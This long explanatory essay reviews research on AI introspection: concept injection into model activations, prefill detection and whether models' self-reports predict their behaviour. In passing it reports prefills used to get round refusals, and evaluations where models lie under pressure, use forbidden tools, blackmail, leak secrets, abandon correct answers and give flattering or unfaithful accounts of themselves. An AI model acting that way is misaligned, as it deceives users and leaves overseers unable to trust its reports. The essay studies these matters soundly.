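Models report their reasons more accurately when researchers ask how much each of several listed considerations matters to them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the method of fitted weights that Morris and colleagues used on people. They first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess, because a model asked how it chooses a flat might otherwise repeat what most people want and be right by coincidence.

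The researchers invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats. Each attribute was given a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained the models on 50 of each character's choices, 5,000 in all, without stating the weights.

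After this training, each model made 50 new choices on behalf of each character. The weights that Plunkett and colleagues fitted to these choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not work out the weights by rereading those choices.

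The researchers then trained the models to report weights correctly for half of the characters and tested them on the other half and on 100 new characters, for whom the models had only their original preferences.

| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models guessing the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
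| Trained preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Original preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Original preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' near-zero scores show that common sense could not have revealed the trained preferences. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest. If reported and fitted weights both roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that they agree on whether an attribute counts for or against an option is

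½ + arcsin(r)/π,

which is about 68 per cent for 0.54 and 77 per cent for 0.75, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Plunkett and colleagues note that the reports after practice were nearly as accurate as those of Morris's participants, whose correlation was about 0.80 for homes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Plunkett and colleagues pooled 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice instead of averaging a separate correlation for each person.

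The improvement on the original preferences is the most promising result, because it suggests the models learned something more general than the answers for the characters they practised on. It is also harder to interpret. A model's original preferences probably resemble ordinary human ones, so common sense could help it report them. Practice may also have taught the models to use the scale better, not just to draw on information about themselves.

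The experiment also does not establish that the models have privileged access to what drives their choices. The original models were less informed than the trained ones because they had never seen the characters' choices. An outsider who had studied the same 5,000 choices could have estimated the weights too. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may also have taught the models to describe his tastes without drawing on whatever drives their choices. Concept injection, in which researchers alter a model's activations and ask what it detects, tests for introspection more directly.

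*Worth the Weight* compared models with 436 people on the same task. Both groups chose between homes that differed on six attributes and then reported, in two formats, how much weight they had given each one. ChatGPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. The reports of three more advanced models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people's.

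The later models may have succeeded partly because they could better infer their weights from their past choices. A model whose earlier choices are still in the conversation can reread them and notice, as an observer could, that it always took the larger home, while people have to rely on memory. The model could then report its weights more accurately than a person without having any better access to its own workings. The models may also have chosen more consistently than people, or by simpler rules, which are easier to report.

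### Why good reports of weights can go with missed hints

The tests of weights and hints measure different things. Plunkett and colleagues note that studies of chains of thought look at what models mention unprompted, while their experiment tested what models can report when someone names the factor and asks for a number. Similarly, a person may know that she dislikes traffic noise but not think to mention it when she explains why she chose a flat.

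The hint test also selects its cases differently. Suppose a model gives each flat a score of

0.6 × price + 0.4 × size,

where a higher price score means a cheaper flat, and then adds 0.05 for any flat that the user has praised. Flat A leads by 0.02 on price and size, but the user has praised flat B, so the model picks B. If someone asks how it weighs price and size, it can correctly answer 0.6 and 0.4. Its chain of thought may dwell on B's extra bedroom, which did count in B's favour, and leave out the praise that settled the choice.

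Over 100 choices, most of them not close, the praise would seldom change the outcome, and the reported weights would match the fitted ones well. A hint test would count only the choices that the praise changed. The model could therefore have an excellent correlation between reported and fitted weights and still get a faithfulness score of zero.

Size is also an ordinary reason to choose a flat, and the experimenters listed it among the attributes. The professor's opinion, by contrast, is not a feature of the answer he favours. A model trained on people's explanations will have seen many that argue for an answer on its merits. It may leave the professor out because such explanations usually don't mention other people's opinions, much as the stocking shoppers cited quality rather than position.

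Researchers could test whether a model lacks information about what moved its answer or just doesn't volunteer it. They could train a model to favour whatever the user praises, as Plunkett and colleagues trained models to prefer low ceilings, without stating the preference in the training examples. They could then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the praise and, in a separate conversation, ask how much praise affects its choices. If the model reported the effect only when asked, the problem would be disclosure, which an instruction or further training might fix. If it denied the effect even when asked, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, asking more questions would not help.

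## Can an AI model tell which outputs it intended?

Asking a model why it said something assumes that the model said it, which is not always true. Some systems let users write part of the model's reply, and some users do this to get round its refusals. Text that someone else writes as part of the model's reply is called a prefill. A model that could tell a prefill from its own words would be making something like a judgement of agency.

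While a model reads a conversation, its activations already contain predictions about its own reply. We can call a word in that reply "intended" if those activations favoured it, without deciding whether a model has intentions in the way a person does.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it made them think of. Lindsey then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

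A bystander who read the conversation could have said the same, because "bread" is an odd response to a crooked painting. The model might likewise have reread the sentence, worked out what it would have said, and noticed that "bread" did not fit. Or it might have drawn on the predictions it made when it first read the sentence.

To separate these explanations, Lindsey changed the earlier activations and left the text alone, a technique called concept injection. Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words:

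v = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

Lindsey then added a multiple of this pattern to the activations h that the model computed while reading the sentence:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If a model had only two activations, with values of (3, 1) for bread and (1, 2) on average, v would be (2, −1), and an injection at strength 2 would add (4, −2). Because the model was about to talk about bread when Lindsey recorded the pattern, the pattern may resemble a plan to mention bread as much as the idea of bread.

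Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when its earlier activations contained the bread pattern, and in some replies it said it had meant the word. Lindsey used 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. The pattern for a random other word had less effect than the matching one, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the result. Injecting the matching pattern later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect.

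The effect also depended on where the injection was made. A network computes its activations in a sequence of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In Opus 4.1, only injections in a certain range of layers produced the effect, and it was strongest slightly over halfway through the network.

Lindsey tested nine commercial Claude models and found the largest effect in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, with smaller effects in many of the others. These comparisons are rough because percentages based on 50 trials have a standard error of up to about 7 points. Lindsey also compared the models at whichever layer and strength worked best for each, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

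### What was the model checking?

The timing resembles that in the mirror experiment by Wegner and his colleagues, in which only instructions heard beforehand increased people's feeling of control. Lindsey's suggestion is closer to the comparator model. Attention heads are network components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Lindsey speculates that some of them might compare the word in the reply with the word that the earlier activations favoured, as the brain is supposed to compare a predicted sensation with the actual one, but did not locate any such heads. The test could not distinguish between the two theories, because both predict that a fitting thought just before an act will lead to a claim of authorship.

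When the model claimed "bread", it was wrong about where the word came from, but it may have been right that it would have said "bread" if Lindsey had not prefilled its answer. In a companion experiment with the same request and no prefill, models often named the injected concept as the word they were thinking of. If the model would have said "bread" anyway, it resembles the participants in Veillette's experiment, who had been about to make the movements that they wrongly claimed.

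But the layers where injection worked best do not quite fit this explanation. In the companion experiment, Opus 4.1 did best when the injection came about two thirds of the way through the network, but injection at that layer was not effective in making the model accept a prefilled word. Apparently, what the model is disposed to say can differ from what it accepts as intended.

Another, less interesting explanation is that the injection may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" no longer looked like an odd response. Lindsey measured whether the model could still repeat the sentence, but a model might copy every word and still interpret the sentence differently. One could check this by showing the model the same exchange as a conversation between two other speakers and asking whether the one who said "bread" had meant to. If the injection made the model say yes just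 as often, the original result would be about which words seem to fit rather than what the model had intended.

The reasons the model gave are easier to judge. After claiming a prefilled word as its own, it explained why the word had come to mind, although Lindsey had typed it. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible explanation. In the "bread" example, it began to explain, then questioned its explanation and backed away from it. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments similarly gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Both the model and the participants accepted a word or choice as their own because of misleading evidence, then came up with a reason for it.

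A model that can correctly say whether it intended an output when asked may still not point out an unintended one unprompted. The models in Tsui's study usually failed to speak up about errors planted in their own replies.

### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey's best-known experiment used no prefill. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought and named the concept correctly. The model also had to report the thought before or while naming the concept, because a model that first writes "amphitheatres" and then reports a thought about them may just have read its own words.

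At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so 10 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 33 per cent. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Correctly naming the concept is less impressive than noticing the injection. Adding a strong enough bread pattern to a model's activations makes it talk about bread whatever the question is, so a model that has already reported an injection will tend to name the right concept. To report the injection, it has to respond to a mismatch between its activations and the context.

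The injection might instead have made the model more inclined to answer yes to anything. Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not answer yes more often. It might also have answered yes to get a chance to mention the concept. Lindsey removed that incentive by inviting the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

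A model can also deny an injected concept that is plainly influencing its reply. After researchers injected the concept "ocean", one model denied having any injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Nisbett and Wilson's participants were similarly unaware of influences on their choices, though a model may also have learned to deny such influences regardless of what its activations contain.

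Lindsey proposes four requirements for introspective awareness. A report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning it would change if the internal state changed. It must be internal, meaning the model does not learn about the state by reading its own output. And the model must represent the state as its own, rather than just voicing an impulse, such as saying "love" because something pushed it towards that word. Lindsey argues that the successful trials meet the first three requirements, but says the evidence for the fourth is only indirect.

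### Why apples?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The results varied greatly with the layer of the injection.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, worst to best layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Also named the concept correctly, worst to best layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
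| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These detection rates leave out garbled and irrelevant replies, which were common at high strengths. They are also not directly comparable with Claude's 20 per cent, which includes only replies that also identified the right concept.

Qwen gave the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" seems to be its default example of a word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. The models then guess, and the injected pattern sometimes shifts the guess towards the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice that something has affected them and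 then supply a plausible explanation.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the grading partly explains why the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept. The automatic grader had instructions to be very lenient and to accept "cold" for "snow" or "hamburger" for "food", so it counted any guess close to the injected concept as correct and marked only unrelated guesses as wrong. The grading does not explain why so many of the wrong guesses were "apple".

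Three further experiments do not depend on this. First, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its rate of detection by no more than 11.4. They also stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but at the middle and later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often, so the injection must have been helping it to find the word while it wrote. Finally, they found that "Apple" and other wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. We would not expect correct guesses to come later if the model had read the concept from its activations at the moment of detection.

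Lederman and Mahowald also made the check for a yes-bias much stricter. At many layers, an injection made Qwen and Llama as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought, which they had no way of knowing, as to say that they had received one themselves. At one of the better layers, an injection made Qwen say 29 per cent of the time that it could feel its hands, after a message claiming that a researcher might have given it the sensation. Qwen also said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent of coherent replies. At that layer, it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some of the detection is real.

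These results make zero false alarms less reassuring, because Lindsey and his successors counted false alarms when they had injected nothing. The cow question measures how often a disturbed model says yes to a strange question in the same format, and that rate is well above zero. The model's yes answers about an injection are evidence that it detected one in itself only to the extent that they exceed this rate.

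In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that the models had direct access to their own states, because at some layers the models reported injections in themselves much more often than in another model. The researchers later found that the question about the other model was also much longer. When they asked a model about itself in a similarly long question, it reported few injections too, so they are now less confident in their earlier conclusion.

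### Altered activations or altered text?

A model that only notices that something is odd might react the same way to a strange message as to a strange activation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials with unaltered activations in which the text told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. They used open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families because researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter Claude's activations.

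When they could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected some injected thoughts and raised few false alarms, as Claude had. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the text had changed. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. With this option, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injected thought", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B hardly detected anything with either set of answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in Lindsey's test may reflect a general sensitivity to anomalies.

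The two-answer result is weak evidence against Lindsey's interpretation, because a message declaring the model to be obsessed with volcanoes probably does change its activations, and the model had no better answer available. The three-answer result is stronger evidence, but it rests mainly on Llama. Gemma and Qwen mostly reported nothing, so they failed to detect the changes, and their answers are little evidence of whether they could tell one kind from the other. A model might also detect a change without being able to tell which kind it is, just as someone can notice a real pain without being able to say whether it comes from a tooth or the jaw.

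Lindsey has some evidence that Claude can keep an injected concept apart from the text it reads. In the companion experiment, the models could name a concept injected over a sentence and, when asked separately, repeat the sentence word for word. All nine did well above chance, so the injected concept did not simply show up as extra text. But Lindsey did not ask them to say which of the two had been altered, which Llama could not do.

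In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models for a more specific report. They labelled ten words in a text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". They took the answer from the model's first output, so the model could not use its own earlier text as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. Averaged over six labelling schemes, accuracy was 54 per cent for Qwen3-4B, 44 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 66 per cent for Gemma-3-12B.

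When Zou and colleagues put the concept words into the text instead of injecting them, the models rarely picked out the position. The models also scored below chance when the injected patterns were random but of the same size. An odd word or a large disturbance was therefore not enough to produce the correct reports. The figures still overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials. False alarms were also common under some conditions. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

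### A default answer of "no"

The low detection rates might mean that the models rarely register an injection, or that they register it and still answer no. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the cause inside Gemma3-27B. They found a group of features (recognisable patterns in the activations), which they call gates, that push the model towards answering no by default. Other features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to unusual activity soon after the injection and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on the same gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming can vary separately.

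Developers often train models to refuse certain requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

It is tempting to conclude that the model had become much better at introspection, but a change in its readiness to say yes could explain the whole increase. Psychologists measure how well someone tells two situations apart with

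d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. For the altered Gemma, d′ is 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8. If the original Gemma had the same d′ and a detection rate of 10.8 per cent, it would give a false alarm in about one trial in 900. The researchers could easily have seen none. On this calculation, removing the refusals need not have given the model any new information about its activations.

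Another result supports this. Macar and colleagues trained a set of numbers to add to the model's activations, and detection of concepts not used in the training rose by 75 percentage points, without more false alarms. The numbers were the same on every trial, so they carried no information about whether an injection had taken place, and the model must already have had that information. Lederman and Mahowald also found traces of this information in Qwen and Llama. When the models denied an injection that had taken place, the balance between "yes" and "no" in their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more than it did without an injection, and the later layers reversed this.

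Training affects whether a model can tell when a concept has been injected, as well as setting its threshold for saying so. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, it still claimed detection more often without an injection than with one. It first told the two apart after a stage that trained it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. None of this training was about injected concepts, and it is unclear why it helped.

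### Introspection, anomaly detection or both?

The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues reserve it for a separate process that monitors the model's other processes. They point out that a model also uses its activations to decide whether a film review is favourable, which nobody calls introspection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is a form of introspective access, provided that the model's report depends on the internal change, does not come from reading the output, and does more than put the injected pattern into words.

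Both descriptions can be true of the same mechanism. Some models report changes that appear nowhere in the text. An outsider who saw only the conversation could not do this, which is roughly what Song and colleagues require for privileged access. But the mechanism in Gemma looks much like a general alarm, which signals a disturbance without identifying it, and nobody has shown that the mechanism represents the disturbance as the model's own thought.

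General anomaly detection explains the prefill result less well. A detector that ignored content should respond the same way to any injected concept, but Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the prefilled word "bread" as intended when Lindsey injected the concept of bread. Its answer depended on whether its earlier activations matched the word. This is closer to checking authorship than anything in the detection experiments, though the injection may only have made the word seem to fit the sentence.

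It is also the result with the least independent support. Of these researchers, only Lindsey has asked models whether they intended what they said, and tested only Claude models released before Sonnet 4.5. The evidence for the mechanisms comes from other models, some of them much smaller, and Claude may not work the same way.

| Study | Models | What the model had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1 | Whether it meant a word; whether it detected an injected concept, and which |
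| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | Whether it detected an injected concept, and which |
| Singh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen2.5-72B | Whether someone had altered its activations, its text or neither |
| Macar and colleagues | Mainly Gemma3-27B, also Qwen3-235B and OLMo-3.1-32B | Whether it detected an injected concept, and which |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Where in the text the injection was |

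In ordinary use, the company that runs the system can keep a record of which words came from a prefill, so nobody needs the model's answer to find out who wrote a word. The model's answer is better evidence of whether the word matched what it was about to say. Researchers can check that too, by replaying the conversation up to that point and reading the probability the model gave to the word. If a model says it didn't intend a word to which it had given a probability of 90 per cent, or says it intended one to which it had given almost none, its report is probably wrong.

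## Do AI models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour?

Researchers can check a model's claim about a single word by reading the probability the model gave that word. They have no such figure for how often a model would lie under pressure in untested situations. Asking the model takes much less work than staging those situations, but its answer is useful only if it is about that model in particular.

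### A description that would fit any assistant

Suppose a model reports that it makes more mistakes in law than in geography, and tests confirm this. If most models have the same weakness, the model could have based its answer on what people have written about AI systems, without using any information specific to itself.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues say that a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. They reject a looser definition, proposed by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires only that an accurate report be causally linked to the internal state. Suppose an experimenter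 takes a sleeping woman's temperature, and she wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says that she has a fever. Her report is causally linked to her internal state, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

Song and colleagues tested whether four models could report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks from a model's likely next words. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if the request was for a crazy sentence and "low" if it was for a factual one. Their judgements were no more accurate than chance or than those of a different model that read the same request and sentence.

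Temperature is a hard test of self-report, because the program applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities. The network can infer the setting only from the words that come out, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can report states that it does compute.

A model's self-description is more useful for predicting behaviour that takes a lot of work to observe. If we want to know how a model would answer one short question, we can ask it that question. But a description of how it behaves across hundreds of long tasks could save a lot of testing, if it were more accurate than an outsider's guess.

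### Predicting nine kinds of behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) tests whether models can give such descriptions. It covers nine behavioural evaluations, each divided into conditions. In the test of whether models give way to users, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a right answer when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar measured these rates, asked the model to predict them, and correlated the predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model can therefore score well by predicting which subjects it gives way on most, even if it misjudges how often it gives way overall.

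Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each leading model twice, once with reasoning switched off and once with it set to low, giving twelve entries in total. They left out cases where a model's behaviour was too constant or too noisy to predict, and fixed their methods and main claims before scoring the final set of conditions.

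When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions or scenarios used in the test. But when they saw the same material and were asked what capable AI agents in general would do, their answers had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour.

| Behaviour | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
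|---|---|---|
| Treating people differently by demographic group in decisions such as loans and parole | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Abandoning a right answer when the user objects | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Picking a wrong answer because it earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Making a change that an airline's policy forbids | 0.11 | −0.09 |
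| Handing an airline customer over to a human agent | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average over all scored cases | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The difference between the two averages could easily be chance, so removing the model from the question did not make the answers clearly worse. Models also showed no special insight into themselves when they were shown their own measured rates in other conditions. Their predictions then had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour, compared with 0.28 for predictions that another model, Claude Sonnet 4, made from the same record.

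### Do other models know it better?

Blandfort and Pawar also compared a model's behaviour with the average of what the other models said about themselves after seeing the exact test material. The correlation was 0.35, even though none of those answers described that model.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other models know a model better than it knows itself, because averaging cancels out individual errors. If k models' answers each correlate r with a target and ρ with one another, their average (after putting the answers on a common scale) correlates

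r / √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

with the target. With ten models, r = 0.25 and an invented ρ of 0.45, this gives 0.35. The average can therefore beat the model's own answer even if no single model does.

A fairer comparison considers each model's answers separately. These correlated 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so a model's answers about itself predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own.

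This is only evidence of poor self-knowledge if the models behave differently enough for there to be something particular to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's reliable variation that is specific to it as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. The share is only about 0.04 for exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard. For the airline tests it is much larger, up to about 0.97.

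Self-knowledge should therefore be easiest to detect in the airline tests, where models did better when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general. However, each correlation is based on only seven conditions per model, and the average of other models' self-predictions predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own. The models also had to predict a long conversation after seeing only the start of each task. These results are too uncertain to show self-knowledge, but they are also the weakest evidence against it.

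Another result is consistent with models having a little self-knowledge. When models predicted their own behaviour from the exact test material, their predictions had a partial correlation of 0.12 with what they did (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.20), after adjusting for how other models behaved on average. Some of this correlation may come from reading the material well, which an outsider could also do.

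### Flattering answers

Models predicted more favourable rates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. With the exact material, the gap was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it is less reliable than the claims they had fixed in advance.

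The wording may explain some of the gap, because a model may treat "Would you do this?" as a request to state its policy and a question about a hundred AI agents as a request for an estimate. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 per cent of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent when only the subject of the question changed. Similarly, Moran's gambler can say "I won't gamble" to express a resolution rather than forecast whether it will last. Whatever explains the answer, a developer who takes a model's "I would not" as a forecast will underestimate the risk.

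More capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar compared leading and smaller models on four evaluations and found that the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the leading models. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement remains possible. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports (r = 0.48), but this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). Where reasoning made predictions from the exact material more accurate, it also helped models predict the behaviour of AI agents in general.

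### Habits, advice and personality

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour in everyday tasks. Eighteen models carried out 86 tasks three times each, and an automated judge classified their habits on 23 points, such as when they asked the user questions. Fourteen of the models then chose the options that best described them. Their most frequent choice matched their most common behaviour 50.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. The scores ranged from 34.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

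However, someone who knew how most AI assistants behave, and assumed that every model was typical, would probably also beat random guessing. The 50.9 per cent therefore shows that the descriptions contain some information, but not that the information is specific to the model being described.

Models can also describe one disposition and show another when they give advice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from personality questionnaires into about 2,300 dilemmas in which a user has to choose between two actions. It compared 25 models' self-ratings with the advice the models gave, using only dilemmas on which people disagreed. Every model rated itself below 4 out of 7 for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

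Those two figures do not strictly contradict each other. How often a model recommends the impulsive action depends on how attractive the dilemma makes it, so recommending it in half the dilemmas need not correspond to a self-rating in the middle of the scale. The more telling result is that self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice. If models knew only what assistants are generally like, their self-ratings could put them in the right order only by luck.

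*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) also compared models with one another. Human personality questionnaires might suit AI systems badly, so Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five consistent traits. In addition, 151 people read samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests and rated the models on the same traits.

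The average correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings limited the correlations that Contreras could have observed, but those limits were between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, well above the average. Self-reported caution correlated −0.14 with the ratings, even though caution was the trait that people rated most reliably. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval includes zero. The models' consistency was therefore no sign of accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong description of itself 30 times.

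### Training a model to predict itself

Two earlier studies had more encouraging results, but both gave the models extra training. In *Looking Inward* (October 2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict how they would answer hypothetical prompts, for instance whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its average accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

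Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match, even though that training included no new examples of self-prediction.

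This is a comparison with an informed outsider, and Song and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged access. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an objection that some of the same researchers had already raised. They found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would lead us to expect. This explains the advantage without removing it, since no other model is as similar to a model as the model itself. But it suggests that the model may get the answer by partly running the calculation it would use to reply, not by observing a tendency. An outsider could do much the same by giving the model the original prompt, so on a strict reading of the cost condition this may not count as introspection.

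Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting single replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the average correlation for its direct self-reports about general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. This supports Binder and colleagues' result, but only for a narrower ability than describing how one usually behaves. Binder and colleagues had also found that models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories.

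Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the activations that produce a single reply already contain information about it, so training only has to connect that information to the report. No single calculation contains information about how often a model gives way across hundreds of questions. Training can still teach the model a figure for that type of question, as it might teach any other fact, but the figure will not help with other types.

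### When learning changes the behaviour

Training a model to describe its general tendencies can change those tendencies, because the same network produces both the behaviour and the description. Suppose a model gives way to users 30 per cent of the time, and its developers train it to say so. The training adjusts weights that also affect how it responds to users, so it may now give way 45 per cent of the time. Its description would then be out of date, and training it to say 45 per cent might change its behaviour again.

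Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their own rates of answering yes to various kinds of question, then measured how much more readily each model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant saying yes rather than no. The training shifted this gap by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B but only 5 in Gemma-4-31B.

Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama's self-descriptions partly reflected its old behaviour. Yet in their results, its predictions correlated 0.93 with its new behaviour, up from 0.46 before training, so it had still learned a good deal about how it now behaved.

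The training can also make a model look more self-aware by making its behaviour more typical. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour in the discrimination test rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect self-knowledge. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models made smaller gains on the same test, and none of the training brought consistent gains across the other evaluations.

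### Describing a trained-in habit

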